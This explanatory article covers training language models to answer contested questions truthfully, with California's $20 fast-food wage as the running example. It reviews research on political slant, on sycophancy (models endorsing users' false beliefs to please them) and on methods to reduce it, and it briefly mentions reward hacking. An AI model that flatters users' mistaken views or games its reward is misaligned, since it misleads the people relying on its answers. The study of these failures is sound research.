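# Incentive-compatible training for truthful AI answers on contested questions

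## What are contested questions, and what would it mean to reward truthful answers to them?

Contested questions are those on which informed or politically opposed people disagree, whether about facts, the weighing of evidence, or values. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can get such a question wrong in the same direction for everyone who asks, because the texts they learned from or the people who rated their answers leaned one way. Incentive-compatible training is one proposed remedy. The idea comes from economics, where researchers design payments so that people do best by reporting what they believe. For a language model, it means choosing the training reward so that accurate or candid answers receive more reward than answers that merely please.

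### Forecasts, disputed facts and values

Whether a reward for accuracy can work depends on what, if anything, will settle the question.

Some contested questions are forecasts, such as whether California will have fewer fast-food jobs next year than this year, by the official count. People disagree today, but once the government publishes the count, anyone can compare the answers with it. Such answers can be rewarded directly for accuracy, and the only practical difficulty is waiting for the count.

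Other questions concern facts on which the evidence is currently disputed, such as whether California's last increase in the fast-food minimum wage reduced employment. That question has a true answer, but nobody can observe what employment would have been without the increase. A developer who wants to reward accuracy must therefore choose a stand-in for the truth, such as a published estimate or an expert panel's verdict, and record it in the dataset as the correct answer, or label, even though it may be wrong or slanted.

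Other contested questions are about values, such as whether California should have raised the wage. No count or study will settle that, so an accuracy reward has nothing to compare the answer with. It can still apply to the factual claims people use in the argument, such as how many jobs were lost and how much the remaining workers gained. The Kent A. Clark Center, which polls economists, separated the factual question from the value question in a survey about a federal minimum wage of $9. One item asked whether the increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment. Another asked whether the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits, to make the increase desirable. An economist can consistently agree with both. Users rarely separate the two questions themselves, so a developer has to do it before scoring anything.

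### The California wage rise, and three ways to get it wrong

In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that after two years, employment in the sector was about 3.5% lower than it would have been without the law. *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) finds an effect close to zero. Both papers use the same two official data sources.

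Dube states his results as an elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% change in wages. He estimates that the law raised fast-food wages by about 7%. A conventional comparison of the change in California with the change elsewhere gives an elasticity of −0.19, or a fall in employment of roughly 1.3%. When he weights the comparison areas so that their earlier path matches California's, the elasticity shrinks to −0.04, or a fall of about 0.3%. Across 32 versions of the analysis, his results range from a loss of about 2% to a gain of nearly 2%. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on the choice of comparison, even within one paper. Clemens and colleagues have since revised their paper to discuss Dube's results, and the two sides still disagree.

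The same disagreement appears in the press. Fortune (2026) reported a finding by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the sector lost 18,000 jobs relative to the rest of the labour market. It also reported work by the Berkeley economist Michael Reich, who sees little harm in the law's small effect on prices.

Suppose the true effect was a 2% fall in employment, and many people ask a model about it. The model may tell one user that employment fell by 4% and the next that it did not change, with no pattern in who gets which answer. This is random error, and averaging many answers removes most of it. The model may instead tell nearly everyone that employment did not change. This is systematic error, which leans the same way across many answers, so averaging does not remove it. A model may also be sycophantic, meaning that it changes its answer to fit the user's stated or apparent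 view, without new evidence. For example, it may tell a restaurant owner who complains about payroll that employment fell by 4%, and tell a union organiser that it did not fall. These answers average to the correct 2%, even though both are wrong.

A single wrong answer might be an accident, so one question is not enough to reveal a lean. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for a lean across many questions, starting from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding had a cause, an outcome and a direction of effect. Without seeing the published result, four language models marked which direction a supporter of government intervention would expect and which a supporter of free markets would expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, and in 878 of these the published result matched one of them.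 The researchers then asked 20 models to predict the direction of the effect.

On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the published result matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% of the time when it matched the market one. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a gap in that direction. The prompts gave the economic context and the question but no user opinion, so sycophancy is an unlikely explanation. Harder questions on the market side explain little of the gap, which was still 9.5 percentage points after Lee and colleagues matched the two groups for difficulty.

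This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the published findings favour the interventionist side by 57.7% to 42.3%, so a model that guessed the more common direction whenever it was unsure would produce some of the gap. Second, not all models lean the same way. Claude Opus 4.6, among the newest models in the test, did slightly better on the market side, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Systematic error should therefore be measured separately for each model, and its direction can change between generations.

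### How a model is trained, and where a slant can enter

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues a text in the manner of the texts it was trained on. If most of those texts treat minimum wages as harmless, or as ruinous, its continuations will tend to do the same.

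The developer then usually fine-tunes the base model on written examples of good answers. Next, raters, who may be people or other models, compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses these preference ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. In reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model makes this practical because it can score far more answers than raters could read. A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the main model directly on the rated pairs.

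If one answer to the California question reports a fall of about 3% and another reports little effect, raters who already think wage floors are harmless will mostly choose the second. Even if the raters don't intend it, the reward model then learns to score such answers higher, and reinforcement learning makes them the usual answer for every user, including users who never mention their politics.

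Developers increasingly use programs instead of raters to check answers where they can, but this works only for a narrow range of subjects. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) note in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that the reinforcement-learning data for OLMo 3, a model with openly published training data, consist mainly of mathematics and code.

Ceron and colleagues also examined the data used in the earlier stages. They sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining collections, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. The ratio was 6.28 to 1 in OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples and 4.46 to 1 in its preference data. Political documents made up only about 5% of the pretraining samples and half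 that share of the later data. Still, across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (r = 0.88). A one-sided signal is therefore available at each of these stages, but the correlation does not establish that the documents produced the models' stances, and left-leaning documents are not necessarily false.

How much each stage contributes is less clear. Lee and colleagues compared two base models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family with their finished versions. The base models already had interventionist gaps of 11.5 and 9.9 percentage points, which later training widened to 16.4 and 20.3. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a different pattern when they described clashes between two countries and asked which had acted more justifiably. Six of their seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training (all training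 that follows pretraining), six of the seven families had shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China.

Seven families is a small sample, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. The title is also stronger than the design supports, because comparing models before and after all of post-training cannot separate the raters' influence from that of the written examples. Whether a country acted justifiably is largely a question of value, whereas Lee and colleagues asked about effects with a published answer. The two studies are compatible if pretraining produces much of the lean on economic facts and post-training produces most of the lean on national loyalties, but neither study tests that directly.

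### Honest answers and truthful answers

A truthful answer matches the facts, while an honest answer matches what the model believes. By "believes" we mean what the model's internal computation treats as most likely, without claiming that the model has a mind. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) sets out this distinction for AI systems, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an answer as honest if no other answer is more probable according to the model's own picture of the world.

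An answer can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong, the referee's call is honest but false. Similarly, a model whose internal estimate is that California lost no jobs answers honestly when it says so, even if the state did lose jobs.

An answer can also be true but dishonest. For example, a model may internally estimate that employment fell but have learned from ratings to write that it did not. If employment in fact held up, the model's answer is right only by luck, and the same habit may produce a falsehood on the next question.

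Each property is hard to check. Testing honesty requires some access to the model's beliefs, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as operationally undefined where researchers have no such access. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard, partly because a checker can compare a statement with the world without knowing the model's beliefs. They add that a system required to be honest but rewarded for stating a falsehood can meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Truthfulness works well as a standard for settled facts, such as the boiling point of water, but it helps less with disputed facts because the checkers disagree about them too.

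Rewarding candour alone can get a model to report what it believes, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate. Suppose that after pretraining, a model assigns a 20% probability to the claim that the wage rise reduced employment, when a fair reading of the evidence supports 70%. A reward for candour would lead the model to report 20%. To correct the estimate, training needs information from outside the model, such as recorded outcomes or reliable labels on many related questions.

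### What makes a reward incentive-compatible

A reward is incentive-compatible if, under stated assumptions, reporting your actual belief is a best strategy. A standard example from economics, which Friedl and colleagues also cite, is the Vickrey auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the object is worth to you cannot lower the price you pay if you win, but it can lose you the object.

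The same can hold for a stated probability. For example, a forecaster might believe there is a 70% chance that next year's count of Californian fast-food jobs will be lower. The forecaster can report 70% or a higher or lower number, and receives points once the count is out.

| Stated chance of a lower count | Points if the count is lower | Points if it is not | Average points expected at a true belief of 70% |
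|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 75 |

The last column averages the two possible scores, weighted by the forecaster's belief. For the honest report this is 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51 = 79. Cautiously reporting 50% or exaggerating to 90% lowers the average by four points. The scores come from a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the honest report the highest average score whatever the forecaster believes.

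Reward rules that look plausible often fail this test. Suppose the forecaster receives one point for each percentage point placed on what actually happened. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% earns 58 points on average and reporting 100% earns 70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Rewarding a rater's approval fails in another way. If raters dislike hearing about job losses, the forecaster does best by reporting a low probability of them, whatever the forecaster believes.

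Much depends on the assumptions, which in the table are that someone records the outcome correctly and that the forecaster cares only about points. Friedl and colleagues observe that a reward for true answers can still favour honest ones when the grader's mistakes are unpredictable. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, the reward may favour repeating them.

Applying this to a language model needs one more adjustment, because reward affects a model only in that training strengthens whatever was rewarded. During training the model produces varied answers, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely, without the model having to anticipate a reward. If events to which the model internally gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, reports of 70% score best over many questions, and training strengthens the habit of making them. Friedl and colleagues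 point to a further difference from an auction, in which the auctioneer hands over the object. A deployed model usually receives no reward for the answer it gives a user, so the honest habit has to carry over to questions that nobody scores.

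## Why does curing sycophancy leave other errors in place?

Most existing methods for reducing sycophancy train a model to answer the same way whoever is asking, but a model can do that while giving everyone the same wrong answer. How much this training helps depends on how much of the model's error varies between users.

### Shared error and varying error

Suppose the correct answer is a number, such as the probability that the evidence supports for some claim. For each user, take the difference between the model's answer and the correct one, and square it. The average of these squares over all users, the mean squared error, always splits into two parts:

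mean squared error = (average answer − truth)² + variance of the answer across users

The split holds because each user's error is the sum of two differences, one between the average answer and the truth and the other between that user's answer and the average. Squaring the sum gives both terms in the formula plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the differences above and below the average answer cancel out.

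Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that California's wage rise did not reduce fast-food employment. A model tells union supporters 0.8 and an equal number of restaurant owners 0.4. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The average answer is 0.6, so the shared part of the error is (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09. Each group's answer is 0.2 away from that average, so the variance is 0.04.

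Training the model to ignore who is asking removes only the 0.04. The remaining error depends on the answer the model settles on. If it gives everyone 0.6, the error is 0.09. At 0.4, the error falls to 0.01, but at 0.8 it rises to 0.25, almost twice what it was before the training. The error rises in that last case because the model's deference to restaurant owners had been bringing half of its answers closer to the truth.

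The variance is only a rough measure of sycophancy. It also includes random error, and sycophancy can count as shared error when most users hold the same opinion. If 90% of the users in the example were union supporters, the average answer would be 0.76 and nearly all the error would count as shared, even though the model gives each camp the same answers as before. A fair measurement therefore gives opposed opinions equal weight.

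### How preference training strengthens sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model procedure described earlier, makes a model more sycophantic. They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. This definition excludes errors a model makes when the user has given no sign of such a belief.

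In an idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Sycophancy on a given prompt increases exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the correcting ones. Suppose their average weight is 1.5 times as high. A model that used to agree with the user half the time will then agree 60% of the time, but a model that is sure of its own answer, and so used to agree only 1% of the time, will agree about 1.5% of the time.

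Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers. Increasing the number of answers to pick from produced more sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less on the others.

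The bias behind these rewards favours the user's side, whichever side that is. Balancing the training data between left-wing and right-wing users would not remove it, because raters can prefer agreement in both halves. Shapira and colleagues also consider a second possible bias, in which raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If most raters share a belief, this bias adds to the shared error. A sycophancy test would detect it only on prompts where the user holds the raters' view.

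*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about blaming preference training for sycophancy. Sycophancy is usually measured by how often a model changes its answer. That rate depends on both how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its original answer. According to the paper, post-training changes the firmness far more than the effect of the claim. Two models can therefore change their answers at different rates even if a user's opinion shifts their estimates equally.

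Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps the trained model no more sycophantic than the base model. They have not tested this method in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not correct errors the model makes when the user expresses no opinion.

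### What the main methods hold fixed

Training on synthetic data directly breaks the link between the user's opinion and the model's answer. Wei and colleagues (2023) attached invented user opinions to questions and fine-tuned the model so that its answer did not depend on them. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, reproduce the method with the correct answer as the target. This version uses labels, so it can also correct shared errors if the labels are right. If the labels are slanted, the model learns to give the slanted answer to everyone, including users who would previously have talked it out of that answer.

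A more targeted method adjusts only some of a language model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much each head affects the answer, then fine-tuned only the heads most responsible for sycophancy. They kept the other weights fixed to protect the model's general abilities. The tuning uses labels, but it leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining unchanged, including any errors about a disputed subject.

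Consistency training needs no labels, because the targets come from the model itself. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. In the simpler one, the researchers record the model's answer to a plain question, add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option, and fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer anyway. The other version trains the model so that its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, match on the text that the two prompts share.

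Both versions reduced sycophancy. Before training, Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided the wrong answer a user suggested 67.8% of the time. Training on recorded answers raised this to 79.5%, and training on activations raised it to 80.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sycophantic before training and improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2% with recorded answers. Across all five models in the study, training on recorded answers changed accuracy on the plain questions by less than two percentage points.

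That stability helps preserve knowledge, but it also shows the method's limit. Irpan and colleagues write that consistency training does not teach new good behaviours and assumes the model already behaves well on plain prompts. In the California example, the model learns to give everyone the answer it gave to a neutral question. If that answer was 0.8, it learns to say 0.8 to restaurant owners too. The researchers recommend keeping only the plain prompts the model handles well, but on a disputed question somebody would first have to decide what the right answer is.

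Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, show how often the training targets can be wrong. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,213 questions that each came with a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of them. Without the suggestion, Gemma answered 144 of those 239 questions incorrectly, and Llama answered 114 incorrectly. The method that trains on recorded answers used these wrong answers as targets, so it taught the models to reject suggestions that would have corrected them.

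In a study by Gupta and colleagues, consistency training taught models to give suggestions less weight, but not to judge which ones were right. The researchers took questions that the models answered wrongly on their own, and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed either kind of suggestion more than half the time. All four consistency methods reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Accuracy without any suggestion fell by at most 0.05.

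Consistency training can even increase sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that methods that reliably suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task) consistently made models more sycophantic. As Gupta and colleagues point out, these models were already sycophantic beforehand. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a coherent strategy, whereas reward hacking consists of narrow tricks that vary from case to case. A political lean may also be coherent, in which case selecting for consistency would reinforce it.

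Another approach changes the prompt rather than the model's weights. When a user writes "I'm sure the wage rise cost no jobs", a program rewrites it as "Did the wage rise cost jobs?" before passing it to the model. Mytsyk and colleagues report that Dubois and colleagues (2026) found this kind of rewording more effective than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. The user then receives the model's answer to the neutral question, including any bias in that answer.

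### Pressure and evidence

A model that never changes its mind is not sycophantic, but it is of little use to someone who brings it new information. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) therefore measures both how well a model resists pressure and how well it updates on evidence. Pressure is insistence, confidence or prestige that has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Evidence is anything that should change the probability of the claim, including a user's testimony if the user is a reliable source.

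In ordinary conversation, it is hard to separate evidence from pressure when a user disagrees, because the user may know something. Yang and Yeung solve this by building small puzzles with a known solution. Each puzzle has a hidden fact with two possible values, equally likely at the start, and clues of stated strength. The correct probability follows from these by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The prompt also includes the user's reliability, so the same disagreement can count as evidence in one version and as pressure in another.

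Suppose a model correctly gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and a user says the claim is true. If the user is right 80% of the time, the user's statement is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. The odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, and the probability rises to about 0.63. If the user is right only half the time, the statement carries no information, and the probability should stay at 0.3 however strongly the user insists.

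On 600 such puzzles, pressure flipped Qwen2.5 7B's answers 77% of the time and the 3B version's 91% of the time. Matched changes to the prompt's style or the user's prestige flipped none, so the models were reacting specifically to pressure. They also changed their answers almost every time the clues pointed the other way. But they gave too much weight to what users said. A user whose stated reliability was no better than a coin toss still flipped the 7B model's answer 54% of the time.

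Training a model only to resist pressure also made it almost stop updating on evidence. Before any intervention, it resisted pressure 28% of the time and updated on evidence 88% of the time. After fine-tuning, it resisted pressure in every test, even with phrasings not used in training, but updated on evidence only 1% of the time.

Yang and Yeung propose running the model twice, first on a version of the prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence kept, then on the original prompt. During the second run, a program replaces the model's activations in a few late layers with those from the first. With this method, the model resisted the pressure and updated on the evidence in all 300 test cases. A version that needs only one run resisted 73% of the time and updated 97% of the time. For the full version, somebody has to separate the pressure from the evidence in the prompt, which Yang and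 Yeung acknowledge is harder when one sentence contains both. For example, a restaurant owner who says angrily that the wage rise forced him to lay off two people is both applying pressure and reporting a fact.

Yang and Yeung call a model "incentive-compatible" if its reports respond to evidence but not to pressure. This is narrower than the usual meaning in economics, which concerns rewards. Their two-run method uses no reward and takes the model's answer without pressure as its standard. In the puzzles, that answer was nearly always right (98% of the time for the 7B model), so restoring it also restored the correct answer. If a model leans one way on a question even without pressure, the method would restore that lean.

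In the error formula, variance across users counts as error only when the users have given the model the same evidence. If one user cites a new study and another does not, the model may have good reason to give them different probabilities.

### When rewarding accuracy also reduces sycophancy

A reward for accuracy can reduce sycophancy if the training prompts contain user opinions, because a model that follows a mistaken user then loses reward. Mytsyk and colleagues tested this as one condition in their study of a label-free reward, the Bayesian Truth Serum. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on true-or-false questions that each came with a user's opinion, and rewarded only correct answers. The share of test answers that changed when they added an opinion fell from 23% to 5%.

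The training raised the model's accuracy from 80% to 97% when users stated an opinion, but did not change it when they stated none. This may be because the questions covered general knowledge and common myths, on which the model probably already made few errors when no opinion was given.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained gains on neutral questions as well. Their training prompts included a claim about what most people believe, such as that 90% choose a certain option. The claim was right half the time, so neither following nor opposing it was a useful rule. Training rewarded correct answers, added a bonus when the model answered correctly despite a false claim, and penalized it for following one. Correct answers earned no bonus when the claim was true, because a bonus there could have taught the model to follow the crowd.

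Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3% on questions with a false claim attached, and from 66.2% to 80.8% on validation questions with no claim attached. The training also rewarded use of a required format, so part of the improvement may come from fewer unreadable answers. The claims were about majority opinion, not the user's own view, but Wang and colleagues also found more resistance to appeals to authority, which the training had not included.

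If the training prompts contain no opinions, the reward does not directly depend on how the model responds to them. Suppose such training corrects the neutral answer in the California example to 0.3, but a user's opinion still shifts the answer by 0.2 in either direction. The model now tells union supporters 0.5 and restaurant owners 0.1. The shared error is gone, but the variance is still 0.04.

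Training on questions that include no user opinion can still change how sycophantic a model is. As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the models' own answers to questions with no suggestion attached, mixed with general instruction data. Afterwards, Llama was more likely to follow suggestions and Gemma was less likely to. This training did not reward accuracy, but it shows that the effect on sycophancy can go either way and has to be measured. An accuracy reward might also reduce sycophancy indirectly, by making the model more confident in correct answers and so less easily swayed.

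### A test that separates the two errors

To tell the two errors apart, a tester can ask each question three times, with a user who supports the claim, a user who opposes it, and no stated opinion. The tester then records how much the answer changes between users and its signed error (the answer minus the truth). The table shows how four imaginary models would do on a claim whose correct probability is 0.3.

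| Model | User opposes the claim | No opinion | User supports the claim | Gap between opposed users | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted and sycophantic | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Slanted only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Sycophantic only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The "slanted only" model would get a perfect score on a count of flips. In a more extreme case, some of Mytsyk and colleagues' training runs produced models that gave the same answer to everything. These models never flipped, and the researchers noticed the problem only because accuracy had dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing.

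Flip counts can also miss sycophancy. The "sycophantic only" model's estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, but a yes-or-no test would record no flips because the model never rates the claim as more likely true than false. Asking for probabilities reveals the change. It also helps with the problem raised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, since a tester can see how close each neutral answer was to flipping.

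Signed error has to be measured over many questions. For each one, the tester marks which political side the error favours, so that errors in the same direction add up. The set should include equal numbers of true and false claims that are welcome to each side. Otherwise a model that always answers 0.5 would seem to lean against whichever side is right more often. Lee and colleagues compare economic findings that match interventionist expectations with those that match free-market expectations, which covers the "no opinion" column of such a test.

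The users' opinions should be correct in some prompts and wrong in others, because Gupta and colleagues showed that a test with only wrong suggestions cannot distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. Their results are also a reason to vary where the opinion appears. Two of the four consistency methods worked well when the suggestion came at the start of the prompt but removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence when it came at the very end.

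A tester can measure the gap between a model's answers to users with opposing views without knowing the truth, so this measure works even for questions of value. Measuring signed error requires a correct answer to compare with. On a disputed fact, such as the effect of California's wage rise on jobs, the result therefore depends on whose estimate the tester records as correct. A model that reports no job losses has almost no error by Dube's figures but a clear lean by those of Clemens and colleagues.

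## Do people answer partisan factual questions more accurately when paid for accuracy?

Rewarding accuracy requires a known correct answer. Many political questions have one, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, and political scientists have used them to test whether paying people for accuracy changes what they say. Payment usually brings Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer together. There is less evidence that it makes answers more accurate, and researchers disagree about why it has any effect.

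### Why people might give an answer they doubt

In surveys, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan, a Republican president. Republicans are more likely to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, a Democrat. Many scholars took such gaps as differences in belief. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) considers another explanation, that some respondents enjoy supporting their party and will give an answer they think is probably wrong. This expressive answering is often called cheerleading.

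In their model, respondents choose the answer with the highest value to them:

value of an answer = (1 + payment) × probability that it is correct + party bonus

The 1 stands for the satisfaction of being right without payment, and the payment is measured in the same units. The party bonus applies only to the answer that makes the respondent's own party look good.

Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 30% chance that inflation rose under Reagan. She values a correct answer at 1 and gets a party bonus of 0.6 for saying "rose". Without payment, "rose" is worth 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 to her and "fell" is worth 0.7, so she says "rose". With a payment of 1 for a correct answer, "rose" is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and "fell" is worth 1.4, so she says "fell".

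Payment doesn't change a respondent's answer if she thinks the two answers are equally likely, because it adds the same expected reward to both. Even a slight preference for the answer that favors her party then decides which one she gives. Payment also has no effect if she sincerely believes her party's answer, for example that inflation rose. A partisan gap that remains after payment can therefore come from ignorance, real disagreement, or a party preference too strong for the payment to outweigh.

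Paying for "don't know" helps identify people who are unsure. Suppose the Democrat is evenly split, her party bonus is only 0.2, and a correct answer pays 1. Answering "rose" is then worth 1.2 to her. In an illustration by Bullock and colleagues, "don't know" is worth 1.25, with 0.5 for its honesty and 0.75 from the payment, so she would now admit that she doesn't know.

### How far payment closed the gap

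Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in a national online survey in October 2008. Participants had 20 seconds for each question, which left little time to look anything up. For about half of them, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, worth roughly 17 cents per correct answer. The analysis covers the 419 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans.

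The second experiment, in 2012, compared three groups of online workers that together included 795 Democrats and Republicans. One group received a flat bonus of 50 cents. Another received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. The third received the same payments for correct answers, plus a fifth to a third as much for each "don't know".

In both experiments, the researchers placed answers on a scale from the most Republican to the most Democratic. The table gives the gap between the parties' average answers as a percentage of that scale.

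| Payment | Gap in 2008 | Gap in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| None for accuracy | 11.8% | 14.5% |
| For correct answers | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| For correct answers and "don't know" | not tested | 2.8% |

Paying for correct answers reduced the partisan gap by 55% in 2008 and by 60% in 2012, and also paying for "don't know" brought the reduction to about 80%. The 2008 figure may be slightly too high because the researchers kept only the eight questions on which the unpaid group had shown a clear gap, which favours questions where chance had widened it.

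When participants were paid for answering "don't know", they chose it for 48% of their answers. They otherwise answered by moving a slider that covered a fifth of the possible range, so a blind guess had about a 20% chance of being right. At the lowest rate, "don't know" paid the same as a blind guess would earn on average, so anyone who could rule out part of the range could expect to earn more by guessing. Bullock and colleagues conclude that many participants were aware that they didn't know the answers, though some may have preferred a certain payment to a gamble.

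The scoring also contributed to the 80% reduction. It placed Democrats and Republicans who answered "don't know" at the same point on the scale, so the gap would have vanished if everyone had given that answer. The smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the parties came to agree on the facts.

The journal version, by Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), has the same title and reaches the same conclusion with nearly the same numbers. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, cite its reductions as 56%, 60% and 80%. They also report that participants answered "don't know" 46% of the time when paid for that answer, and 15% of the time when it was available but unpaid.

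The gap between the parties' answers can shrink without the answers becoming more accurate, because both parties could move towards the same wrong number. Bullock and Lenz say the 2015 paper did not examine accuracy. They also describe two similar experiments that paid $1 or $2 per correct answer. Payment halved partisan bias on average, from 12% to 6%, but made answers more accurate in only one experiment.

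### Paying for accuracy and paying for approval

Four experiments with 3,364 Americans directly measured how accurately people judge political headlines. Participants said whether each of 16 headlines was accurate. Half were true, and equal numbers of true and false headlines suited each party. In the first experiment, offering up to $1 for accuracy raised the average number of correct answers from 10.4 to 11.0. It also reduced partisan bias by 31%. The researchers defined this bias as the number of headlines a participant called true that suited their own party, minus the number they called true that suited the other party.

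The improvement came mainly from true headlines that suited the other party. Unpaid participants accepted 38% of these and paid participants 52%. Payment did not significantly change how people judged false headlines from either side.

The second experiment added a competing reward. Some of its 998 participants earned money for identifying which headlines members of their own party would like if the participants shared them on social media. Others earned money both for doing this and for judging accuracy. The table shows the average number of true headlines participants accepted minus the average number of false ones.

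| What participants earned money for | True minus false headlines accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.02 |
| Judging accuracy | 3.01 |
| Predicting what their party would like | 1.78 |
| Both | 2.42 |

People paid both for accuracy and for predicting their party's tastes were significantly less accurate than people paid for accuracy alone, and not significantly more accurate than the unpaid group. Participants who only predicted their party's tastes scored slightly below the unpaid group, but that difference could be due to chance. They also said they would share more news that suited their own side, whether it was true or false.

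### Payment cannot supply a missing fact

People who are paid for accuracy may still not know the answer. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) paid 990 online workers for accuracy. Participants stated the probability that a claim was true, then received four hints from a computer, one at a time, and could revise their answer after each. They knew that the hints were right three times out of four on average.

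Hill used a payment rule called the crossover method, under which honesty is the best strategy. Participants state the probability that a claim is true, and a lottery's chance of winning is set at random. If that chance is higher than the stated probability, the participant gets the lottery. Otherwise, they get a bet that pays if the claim is true. Suppose someone believes a claim is 60% likely but states 80%. If the lottery offers a 70% chance, they get the bet, which is worse by their own estimate. Understating the probability can instead leave them with the lottery when they think the bet is better.

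One false claim was that Mitt Romney won less than 48% of the votes cast for him and Barack Obama in the 2012 presidential election. Before any hints, participants gave it an average probability of 75%, with Democrats averaging 80% and Republicans 68%. Both parties leaned toward the wrong answer even though the payment rule rewarded honest reports. After four hints, the overall average had fallen to 48%.

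Across the political claims, participants revised their beliefs about 73% as much as Bayes' rule requires. They responded almost perfectly to hints that agreed with their initial view, but only 59% as much as they should have to hints that contradicted it. Even so, the average belief in each party moved towards the truth on every claim. In a second experiment, people also revised their beliefs too little about the length of a day in Doha, so politics cannot be the only reason.

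Hill paid all the participants, so we cannot tell from the study whether payment itself improved learning. The study does separate what people are willing to report from the information they have, which a survey question combines.

### What does payment change in people?

Payment could narrow the partisan gap by getting people to report what they already believed, or by making them think harder. Bullock and Lenz use the term "congenial inference" for cases where respondents without a ready answer search their memory in a way that favours their party, or fall back on a rule that does. Payment may make that search more even-handed. It might also lead participants to guess what the researcher counts as correct and say that, whatever they believe, which would be a weakness of the method.

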